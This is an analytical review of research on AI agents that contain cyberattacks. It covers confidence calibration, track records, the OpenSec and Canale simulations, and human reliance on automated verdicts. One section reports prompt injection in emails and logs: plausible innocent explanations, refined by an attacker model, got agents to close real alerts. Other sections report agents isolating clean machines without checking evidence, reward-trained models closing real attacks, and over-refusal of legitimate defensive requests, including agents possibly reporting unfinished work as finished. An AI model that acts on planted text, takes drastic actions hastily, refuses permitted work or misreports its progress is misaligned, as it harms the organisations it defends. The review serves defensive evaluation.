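An agent built on a language model can state how confident it is, but recent tests suggest that the number is usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks, then had other agents built on the same models review the results and estimate the chance of success. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the actual success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

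Asking several models may not help much. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. The models may be making the same mistakes, so an SOC could be wrong to treat their agreement as a second, independent signal.

Some newer models overestimate themselves less. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. The models lowered their estimates on the harder of the two task sets, but by less than their success rates fell. These studies concern programming and command-line work, so the size of the error could be quite different for an agent that judges whether a laptop is compromised.

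*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that self-reporting itself causes overconfidence, because an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. The prompt can also determine what the stated confidence means. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an alert-triage agent whose instructions reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. This is a sensible way to sort verdicts by the quality of their evidence, but it doesn't ensure that verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

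Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence at each step of a simulated household task, and rewarded it according to the Brier score once the outcome was known. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. The agent learned to recognise tasks that it would probably fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In an SOC, an agent like this might learn that alerts from database servers are difficult without knowing which of its verdicts on them are wrong. The simulator also reports success or failure immediately, whereas an SOC may wait weeks to learn whether a verdict was right, or may never find out.

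An investigation takes many steps, and calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the verdict. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example of two steps that each succeed half the time, so the calibrated confidence in each is 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if the same hidden cause decides both steps, and zero if the second succeeds only when the first fails. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, when an agent investigating an alert would be deciding whether to isolate the machine.

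### Ranking cases without calibration

A score can be badly calibrated and still rank cases well, placing real compromises above clean machines. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's estimates to 0.01, but their AUROC was only 0.58. Scaling cannot improve the AUROC because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The corrected estimates are well calibrated, but most must lie near the 35% success rate, so they would rarely justify an action that requires 90% confidence.

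*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports the opposite combination outside security. A fast model called Jev chooses among fixed options, such as which tool to use next, and passes the decision to a stronger model when its confidence is below 0.5. Jev's calibration was moderate, with an ECE of 0.129 and a Brier score of 0.103. Yet 250 of the 251 decisions it made alone on a 100-task benchmark were valid, and the one exception was harmless. The cut-off worked because most of the doubtful decisions fell below it. An organisation can use a score like this if it has measured how often decisions above the cut-off are right, but it can't treat the score as p.

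Jev did much worse when it had to decide whether to act at all. On an outside benchmark, it chose the right function 98.4% of the time but correctly judged whether any function was needed in only 52 of 100 cases. Its average confidence in wrong calls was 0.778, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have let some of them through. Deciding whether to isolate a laptop is closer to judging whether to act than to picking the right command. *OpenSec* (2026), which tests incident-response agents, similarly notes that a model that classifies 94% of alerts correctly could still carry out containment on 97% of them.

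Errors can also become more harmful while overall accuracy barely changes. Wu and Lim gave Jev choices in which the most tempting wrong answer was either to look up more information or to make an irreversible change. Accuracy was about 84% when the tempting answer was a lookup and 83% when it was an irreversible change, but wrong irreversible changes rose from 1.7% of decisions to 10%. A test of a containment agent should therefore count wrongful isolations separately from unnecessary queries.

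### Rules that use risk and uncertainty together

Some designs report an uncertainty alongside the risk score to show when the score may be unreliable. *Agentic SABRE* (Kabuye, Issac and Neera, 2026) describes a ransomware detector in which one neural network examines the program file and another examines the program's use of disk and memory. The system runs each network repeatedly with random parts switched off. It takes the average of the results as that network's estimate of the risk, and their spread as its uncertainty. A third network combines the two estimates into a single risk score. The system uses the larger of the two uncertainties, so high uncertainty in either network can prevent automatic action.

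The policy contains a program if the risk is at least 0.99 and the uncertainty is at most 0.229. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person if the risk reaches a lower threshold or the uncertainty exceeds 0.458. It allows all other programs to run.

The lower risk threshold is supposed to be no higher than 0.99, but the published value is 0.999999. The table compares the effects of the published value and a more plausible one, 0.70, on five invented cases.

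| Risk | Uncertainty | Lower threshold 0.70 | Published 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.10 | Contain | Contain |
| 0.995 | 0.30 | Ask a person | Allow |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Ask a person | Allow |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | Allow | Allow |

With the published value, a program with a 99.5% risk score and moderate uncertainty runs without anyone reviewing it, which the second pair was meant to prevent. Correcting the value would fix the problem, but no one would have found it from accuracy figures alone. Anyone adopting such a policy should work through a few cases by hand using its rules.

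In Kabuye and colleagues' results, the software contained about 2% of the cases in each of two datasets on its own and sent 72% and 93% to people, far more than any SOC could review. They report that its risk score is well calibrated, but by their own description about 30% of one dataset is ransomware, and the paper gives conflicting counts of those files. If a score of 0.99 is calibrated there, it would mean a probability of about 2% where one program in 10,000 is ransomware.

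If the risk score p were calibrated for every kind of case, the threshold rule would not need a separate uncertainty estimate, because p would already reflect the uncertainty. The estimate is useful as a warning that a case may be unlike those used to check the calibration. The warning can fail because all the runs of a network can make the same mistake.

### How long a track record must be

An organisation can also ignore the stated confidence and count how often the software's actions were right. If the true precision is q and the actions are independent, the chance of n correct actions in a row is qⁿ. For a precision of 99%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 actions. A run of 299 correct actions therefore supports a precision of at least 99% at 95% confidence.

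| Precision to support | Correct actions in a row | Time at one action a week |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 8 | 2 months |
| 83% | 17 | 4 months |
| 90% | 29 | 7 months |
| 99% | 299 | nearly 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 57 years |

If one action is wrong, it takes 473 actions rather than 299 to support a precision of 99%. By the same method, the 250 valid decisions out of 251 in the test of Jev support a rate of about 98%, or less if decisions within one task tend to fail together. Even a good system can easily fail the 299-action test, since one with a true precision of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting every action right.

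Drastic actions with high thresholds rarely build up a record of their own. Revoking everyone's credentials, which has a threshold of 83%, would need 17 correct uses, and few companies will ever do it 17 times. Audit mode, in which the software only records what it would have done, prevents wrong verdicts from doing harm, but it doesn't make real attacks more frequent. In practice, companies have to justify a drastic action using the record of milder ones, which is weak evidence.

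Somebody also has to check whether each action was right. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence, since the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop may have been on holiday. A track record also measures only an average. If nine actions in ten are obvious cases that the software always gets right, and it is right about 90% of the time on the rest, its overall precision is about 99%, which overstates how far anyone should trust it in a borderline case.

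### Pooling records across customers

A vendor can shorten the wait by combining its customers' records. If 300 customers each have one action a week, the vendor has records of 300 actions after the first week. A figure such as the 99% Microsoft gives for its automatic response presumably comes from pooled records, because few customers could gather enough cases alone.

The pooled figure may not apply to a particular customer. Suppose the software takes the same number of actions at each of 100 customers, and is 99.9% precise at 99 of them but 50% precise at the last, a firm whose engineers use unusual tools. The pooled precision is still 99.4%. That firm has the most reason to want its own record, and a few dozen local cases in audit mode would be enough to reveal such low precision.

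Pooled actions are often not independent either, since one detection rule may trigger actions at many companies on the same morning. If 299 actions came in batches of ten that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only about 30 independent trials and support a precision of about 90%. A customer can judge this if the vendor reports the number of separate incidents and detection rules behind its figure, as well as the number of actions.

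### What can void the record

A track record describes how one system performed on one mix of cases, and both the system and the mix can change. If attacks become ten times rarer after an outbreak ends, a detector's precision falls from 99% to about 91%, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

The part of Kabuye and colleagues' system that watches disk and memory activity was worse at detecting unfamiliar ransomware. Its AUROC was 0.707 on families absent from its training data, compared with 0.961 when training and test cases came from the same families. They report that uncertainty rose for the unfamiliar families and that the system sent such cases to people, as intended. But the thresholds stay fixed once the system is in use, and they suggest recalibrating them regularly on cases that analysts have labelled. Recalibration needs enough recent attacks to learn from,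 so it will lag behind a new family.

An attacker can also avoid triggering the warning. In one test, simulated ransomware disguised its use of memory. Detection fell from 87.9% to 84.7%, while average uncertainty fell slightly instead of rising. The drop in detection is small, but a policy that relies on uncertainty to catch unfamiliar attacks would not have detected it.

When the model changes, the old record may no longer apply. A new version may be better on average and still make mistakes that its predecessor did not, so the organisation needs to run both on the same past cases and examine the differences, especially among verdicts that would trigger an action. Even an unchanged configuration can behave differently from one run to the next. Wu and Lim took an agent that used only the strong model and ran it twice on the same 100 tasks, with the same prompts and the model's randomness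 setting at zero. Fifteen outcomes changed, although total successes rose by only three.

An organisation may be slow to notice that the software no longer performs as well as its record. If precision drops from 99% to 90% and the software acts once a week, there is a 35% chance of no errors in the next ten weeks.

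## Controlled tests of agents that can contain

The builder of a simulated network knows which machines the attacker controls, so they can check whether each isolation was correct. In 2026, two researchers working separately gave language models the power to contain simulated attacks and counted the models' mistakes.

### Fifteen steps to stop an attack

In *OpenSec*, Jarrod Barnes of the firm Arc Intelligence describes a test in which an agent responds to an attack as it unfolds. The agent has 15 steps in which to investigate, act and submit a final report. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, reset a user's account or block a web domain. A second language model plays an attacker who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, opens the data and tries to send it out. The attacker can vary its moves but has to keep to that order,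 so the scoring program always has a known correct answer to check against.

The program scores containment by the commands the agent runs and ignores what it writes. An agent gains 1 point for a correct containment and loses half a point for a wrongful one. It loses nothing for failing to contain the attack, because Barnes wanted to expose agents that act too readily. In the threshold rule, B is therefore 1 and C is 0.5. Ignoring a small deduction for each step, an agent gains points on average by containing anything with more than a 33% chance of being a correct target.

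*The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's online ranking, also caps the penalty at 1 point for each type of action, so an agent that has isolated two clean machines can isolate more without further penalty. In the first published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 3.46, although it made a wrongful containment in 97% of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72% and had the lowest score, 2.76. Barnes warns against deploying an agent on the basis of its total score alone.

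### What eight models did

The first results covered four models, each tested in 40 runs, which Barnes calls episodes. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) later gave new figures for those four and added four more. The first four rows below show the original models.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Wrongful actions per correct one | Actions preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
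|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.45 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 0.44 | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 0.44 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 0.42 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 0.21 | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0.39 | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.79 | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 0.69 | 26.7% | 10.6 |

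The second column of percentages, which Barnes calls the false-positive rate, is the share of episodes with at least one wrongful containment. This differs from the usual meaning of the term, since every episode contains a real attack. If an agent isolates the right machine and resets the right account but also blocks one harmless domain, the whole episode counts as a false positive.

The agents' results look better when measured by the ratio of wrongful to correct actions. (Barnes calls this ratio the blast radius, although his first paper used that name for the number of wrongful actions per episode.) GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrongful actions for each correct one, so about 69% of its actions were right. That is about two correct actions for every wrongful one, although Barnes writes that an agent with GPT-5.2's false-positive rate "creates more incidents than it resolves". A precision of 69% would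 easily justify isolating the laptop in the earlier example and would barely justify isolating the payment server. Precision would be lower on a real network, where most of the cases an agent examines contain no attack.

Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes in a much smaller share of episodes than GPT-5.2, mostly because it acted less often. It contained something in 25 of its 40 episodes and made a mistake in 18 of those, or 72%. Its ratio of wrongful to correct actions was almost the same as GPT-5.2's. In the other 15 episodes, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and submitted a report without containing anything, and the attacker reached the final stage every time. The scoring did not penalise it for not acting.

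Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated. He uses "calibrated" to mean restrained, since the test does not compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it is right. He suggests that Anthropic's published priorities for its models may explain the caution, though he can't confirm it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which both made a wrongful containment in more than 90% of episodes.

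### How firm the figures are

With 40 episodes per model, the true share of episodes with a wrongful containment could plausibly be from 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and from 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges should probably be wider, because the later test lists only 20 scenarios at the difficulty Barnes used, so the 40 episodes may include repeats.

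Wrongful containment rates also changed between the two sets of results. In the first, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek contained something in every episode and made a wrongful containment in 90% to 97% of them. In the second, which used a changed set of scenarios, DeepSeek's rate fell from 90% to 65% and Sonnet 4.5's from 72% to 45%. Barnes also found during development that models were less willing to act when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source and reliability. A company should therefore expect different rates on its own network, even with the same model.

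Some of the test settings may have encouraged hasty action. The instructions listed every containment command with an example. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, each reply was limited to 600 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and the test did not ask any model to reason at length before acting. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not do so. Kimi K2.5 reasons by default, but it wrongly contained something in 18 of the 21 episodes in which it acted, so the results don't show that more reasoning would have helped.

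### Looking before acting

The table's last two columns concern how the agents reached their decisions. Time to first containment is the step at which the agent takes its first containment action. The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions taken after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target. If an agent isolates a compromised laptop without first checking any logs that mention it, the action counts as correct containment but lowers the evidence-gated rate.

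By this measure, GPT-5.2 took 62.5% of its actions without first looking at the evidence. It repeatedly made the same mistakes, isolating the machine an attacker would usually move to next and blocking harmless billing and personnel sites. All eight models began with almost the same sequence of queries whatever the scenario. Barnes concludes that they follow habits learned in training regardless of the evidence in the current case. Such a model could build a good track record on familiar attacks and then fail on the first one that doesn't fit those habits.

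But fetching evidence did not prevent mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest evidence-gated rate and still made a wrongful containment in 92.5% of episodes, while GPT-5.2 Codex had one of the lowest rates and made the fewest wrongful actions for each correct one. The rate measures only whether the agent fetched trusted evidence about the machine, and that evidence may show nothing wrong with it. A company that requires evidence before isolation would also have to check what that evidence shows.

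Developers have since replaced all eight models with newer ones. *SecRespond* (2026), a later benchmark, tested 23 models on writing a report and a repair plan for each of ten compromised cloud machines, using copies of the machines' disks and the security alerts. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but had difficulty finding intrusions that had raised no alert. No model completed both the detection and the repair plan for any machine. The models did not have to contain a live attack, so the results provide little evidence about wrongful isolation. The results are more relevant to releasing a machine from isolation, since an agent that misses intrusions without alerts could reconnect a laptop that still has an intruder on it.

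### The power to isolate and the power to close

The earlier comparison between automatic and human containment comes from Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. He simulated an organisation of 200 people and 343 managed devices that produces over 400,000 log events a day. Some events come from innocent work that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combines suspicious signals into alerts, and a language model labels each alert malicious, benign or in need of review. The run contained 73 attacks, but only 39 of them caused an alert, so neither people nor the model could contain the other 34.

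In the comparison, people contained 32 attacks and the software, acting at a confidence of 0.8, contained 17. People read 76 alerts a day to do this, compared with 6 when the software acted. The software's median time was about 20 minutes shorter, but the two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the difference on the same attack could be larger or smaller.

Most of the labour the software saved came from closing alerts. It reduced the workload by 70 alerts a day, of which it closed 54 as benign and 16 led to an isolation. If it had been allowed to isolate but not to close, people would still have had to read 60 alerts a day.

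Closing alerts also accounts for most of the missed attacks. The daily totals match those of Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller of two Google models that Canale tested. Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks. It contained 17 of the remaining 22, or 77%, which is close to the 82% of all 39 that people contained.

A company can grant the power to isolate machines separately from the power to close alerts, although Canale did not test isolation alone. An agent that can only isolate leaves its other cases in the queue, where a person may still find an attack it misjudged. Nobody has a reason to complain about a wrongly closed alert, whereas an employee will probably complain if the agent wrongly isolates their laptop.

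### What a confidence of 0.95 was worth

The daily rates given earlier for the two confidence levels rest on very few actions, because Canale scored only a day and a half of the run. Three of the 24 isolations at a confidence of 0.8 were wrongful, as were two of the 21 at 0.95. Even if each of those 21 had a 95% chance of being right, two or more would be wrong about 28% of the time, so the error rate at the stricter level does not by itself prove that the model was overconfident.

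The closed alerts are better evidence. Canale tried a stricter rule, under which flash-lite could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's own risk score was below 0.9. Flash-lite still closed 17 alerts that showed part of a real attack, along with 38 false alarms. Its confident "benign" verdicts were therefore right about 69% of the time, compared with about 90% for its "malicious" verdicts at 0.95 confidence. The same confidence score can evidently correspond to different accuracy for different verdicts, so a company needs to measure the accuracy of each separately before it lets the model act on either.

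Even the precision of isolation depends on how common attacks are. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day in an organisation of 200 people. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and innocent activity stayed the same, the software would make the same three wrongful isolations but only about 0.2 correct ones over the same period. Its precision at a confidence of 0.8 would fall from 88% to about 7%. That might still be enough for isolating laptops overnight, but the organisation would isolate about 14 clean machines for each compromised one.

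### Letting a fixed policy decide first

Canale then built a pipeline in which fixed rules limit what the model may close. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as do alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model reads the rest and can close only those it labels "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. The pipeline also has a better detection stage, which connects signals from related people, devices and services.

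Over three simulated runs, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output, and whether the other 25 reached them depended on the model. Gemini 4, the larger Google model, cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 25. On three new runs, it lost four attacks that the detection stage had found. Canale accepts that the perfect result was specific to the first three runs.

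He also added the parts of the pipeline one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. The limits on closing kept four more attacks in the first three runs but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the risk rule before the model instead of after it changed no decisions but cut calls to the model by 19%. The better detection stage made a much larger difference. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection stage and 67% with the better one, at the same rate of false alarms. This is partly because the better stage raises several alerts for each attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open.

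A rule based on the model's confidence also fails if the confidence never varies. Canale trained small models on examples that always gave a confidence of 0.9, and the models then output 0.9 with every answer. In the pipeline, one of these models lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. The confidence limit had no effect on this model, but the rule based on the risk score still worked because the model could not influence that score.

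These rules govern closing alerts, and the experiment on automatic isolation did not use them. Canale recommends automatic action only when confidence is high and the blast radius is small, but that experiment varied only the confidence level. No one has tested whether limits on the type of machine would have prevented the wrongful isolations.

### Training on the wrong prices

Both researchers tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding correct decisions. After training on the OpenSec scores, it contained something in 75% of episodes and wrongly contained something in 70%. Barnes first concluded that the model had learned to act less often, and later that it had learned to act more often, in both cases without becoming more accurate. Both conclusions rest on a comparison with Sonnet 4.5, whose figures had changed in between. A comparison with Qwen3-4B before training would have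 been more informative.

Canale tested his model before and after reward training. Before, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack that it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. The rewards may explain the increase. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 point for closing a real attack. It gained nothing for sending a false alarm to a person and half a point for sending a real attack. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it to a person scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%.

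Those rewards favour closing an alert even when it has a 39% chance of being a real attack, which few security teams would choose to do. Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%. Wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one of two repeated runs and rose slightly in the other. He attributes this partly to the training method, which compares answers within small groups, so the size of a penalty often has no effect. He also could not confirm that the model had learned the 40% rule, because it always reported a confidence of 0.9, which did not reveal its actual estimate. A second pass through the labelled examples, without any rewards, was simpler and worked better, reducing wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks to 13%.

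### Text planted to mislead the agent

Every OpenSec scenario includes prompt injection, planted in material the agent must read, such as emails and logs. A violation is counted when the agent reads the planted text and then runs a command that includes something found only there. In the newer results, crude attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in at most 7.5% of episodes, while text that blended in with ordinary security material succeeded in 15% to 45%. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were the most vulnerable, at 45% and 42.5%, compared with 20% for the older Sonnet 4.5.

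The count probably includes some harmless behaviour, because an agent commits a violation whether it blocks a planted name or only searches the logs for it to check the story. But Barnes is right to worry that intruders could use false evidence to provoke an outage, as in the earlier payment server example.

Canale tested planted text meant to make the model close an alert. Fixed phrases telling the model what to do almost never worked. Canale then had another language model act as an attacker that saw each verdict and tried again. Of the alerts that flash-lite had not already closed by mistake, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. With the confidence and risk limits, it got 30% closed within eight. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded 17% of the time, or 8% with the limits, and did no better with more attempts. The text that worked gave an innocent explanation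 for the activity. Canale's instructions told the model to treat everything it read as data, but this offers little protection against a false explanation, which is also data.

Most attempts made the model more suspicious, and over 80% of them led it to call the case malicious. A real intruder would not normally see the verdicts, and might be isolated after the first failure. Canale also tested the attacker on seven attacks in the full pipeline, and none disappeared from the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the attacker could not write to. Evidence the intruder can't alter seems to protect better than improved instructions to the model, although seven attacks is a small sample.

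### Refusing legitimate work

An agent can also fail to protect a network because its safety training makes it refuse. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

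The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none of those about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. These figures count vague answers as refusals.

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. The students may have mentioned it mostly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to leave it out and tried them again. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of this fall may come from asking twice, because a model may accept a request it refused the first time. The safest conclusion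 is that claiming authorisation didn't reliably help.

This matters for containment because an agent's instructions usually describe it as an authorised defender. Campbell and colleagues argue that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an agent may carry on without the missing analysis and report that it has finished. They did not test this on agents; their study covers single chat questions put to three models from 2024. In OpenSec, where most models readily isolated machines, refusal does not seem to have been a common obstacle. A company can still guard against it with little effort by sending the case to a person whenever the agent refuses a step or leaves one unfinished.

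### What simulation leaves out

Canale describes his positive results as best cases because his simulated organisation keeps complete logs and knows which device belongs to whom. He also tried his detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a practice attack. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, only one alert identified any of the attackers' 169 recorded actions, and it covered 19 of them. The records came from a single source, so the software had little to connect, but many companies also have incomplete records.

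The attacks are artificial too. In the runs where the model caused no missed attacks, Canale's pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types he had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of the types he added later. He wrote both groups himself, and a real intruder may do something that neither includes. Barnes's attacker follows one common sequence and runs no real malicious code.

OpenSec measures time in steps, which cannot be converted into the minutes an intruder needs. Canale's comparison also simulates the human reviewers, drawing their delays at random from a pattern of working hours. Real analysts who read 76 alerts a day would sometimes dismiss an attack or approve a wrongful isolation, so the simulated reviewers' result of 32 contained attacks may overstate how well real analysts would do.

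Neither test measures how much harm a wrongful containment does to the people it affects. In OpenSec, an agent loses half a point for isolating a clean machine, whether that machine is a spare laptop or a server that hosts fifty others, and it has no command to release the machine. The tests can therefore help estimate p, but a company has to estimate B and C from its own network.

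## Experiments and surveys on how people rely on automated verdicts

An approval gate prevents a wrongful containment only if the reviewer can tell a wrong verdict from a right one. Canale simulated his reviewers, so his comparison couldn't show how often real analysts can do this. Experiments on people can measure it, although most involve emails, chatbots or office tasks in which participants don't have to shut anything down.

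Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit code, draws on earlier research on people to distinguish two resulting errors. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving the isolation of a clean laptop. An error of omission is missing a problem that the software did not flag. Requiring human approval does not prevent errors of omission, because the software sends no approval request when it detects no problem.

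### A trial with planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to label 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order and were not told about the agent. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the emails the agent had called malicious first, and saw its verdict and a short explanation for every email. The 59 in the "Blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know an agent had sorted them.

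The emails came from a sample of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and giving each a plausible false explanation. In every queue, the agent flagged five emails as malicious, one of them wrongly, and cleared 20, one of them wrongly. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which exactly matched the rates in each queue.

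Analysts who made an honest attempt earned 35 to 85 dollars, depending on how they ranked for speed and accuracy combined. They scored four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless one.

### What the headline gains include

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and were up to 77% more accurate. These figures estimate how analysts would perform with Microsoft's product, which closes any email the agent calls harmless so that no analyst spends time on it. Bono calculated them by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest, leaving out the planted errors. They do not describe how the Aware group performed on its 25 emails.

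An analyst who sees only malicious emails cannot raise a false alarm, so precision had to be 100%, compared with 42% in the control group. Recall was 88%, compared with 79%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, improved by 77%.

With the planted errors included and 20% of emails malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from closing emails without showing them to analysts, and only 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations. Precision was 88%. Recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Human review improved precision but reduced recall, because the agent found 80% of the malicious emails and analysts then rejected some of its correct verdicts.

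A companion trial covered work closer to credential revocation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 identity administrators tasks involving the rules that decide who can sign in. With the agent's help, accuracy was 48% higher and the tasks took 43% less time. These gains suggest the agent was useful, but they do not show how often administrators would accept a bad recommendation.

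### Whether the analysts rubber-stamped

The table shows how often each group called an email malicious, using the phishing trial's results for the whole queue.

| Agent's verdict | True answer | Emails per analyst | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 1 | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 19 | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 1 | 54% | 83% |

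Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The Aware group accepted 54% of the false alarms, and the control group called 48% of the same emails malicious without seeing a verdict. The difference is not statistically significant, but each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the trial was too small to rule out substantial automation bias. The true effect of showing the verdict could plausibly be anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 25-point increase.

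His other evidence is that the Aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.) Nearly all of those emails came at the front of the Aware group's queue, so some of the extra time may be because the analysts were still getting used to the task. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts, so its results could help show whether the order or the verdicts explain the extra time, but Bono's published breakdown doesn't include them.

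The Aware analysts accepted 88% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts and 54% of its false ones, so they did at least distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones rather than approve everything.

They were much less critical of "harmless" verdicts. The Aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 17% for the control group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the order of the queue may have contributed to it, because the wrongly cleared email always appeared among a long run of harmless ones.

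Agreeing with the agent was nevertheless a sensible strategy under the trial's scoring. By the threshold rule, an analyst who gains four points for catching a malicious email and one for passing a harmless one should call an email malicious if there is more than a 20% chance that it is. The analysts knew that a "harmless" verdict was wrong only about 5% of the time. To justify overruling that verdict, they needed evidence almost five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one.

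An analyst who copied every one of the agent's verdicts would have scored 35 points out of 40. The rates in the table imply an average of about 33 for the Aware group and 29 for the control group. By Lee and See's standard of appropriate reliance, the Aware analysts relied on the agent too little overall, though they trusted it too much on the one malicious email it had cleared.

### What an approval gate adds

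The same rates allow a rough estimate of how human review would affect containment. Suppose a containment agent's positive verdicts are right 80% of the time, and analysts approve them as often as the Aware group did. Of 100 proposed isolations, 80 would be correct and 20 wrongful. The analysts would stop about 9 of the wrongful isolations and about 10 of the correct ones. The share of carried-out isolations that are correct would rise from 80% without review to about 87% with it.

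About half of the isolations that the analysts reject would have been correct. That is far above the 1% threshold for the laptop in the earlier example, so the laptop should be isolated even after an analyst rejects it. Requiring approval for such a machine mostly adds delay and missed attacks.

Mistakes by reviewers also lower the thresholds for more drastic actions. If the analyst stops only 46% of wrongful actions, waiting saves on average 46% of C, the cost of a wrongful action. The payment server's threshold then falls from 67% to 48%, and the threshold for revoking everyone's credentials from 83% to 70%. Both would fall a little further if the calculation included the correct actions that the analyst stops.

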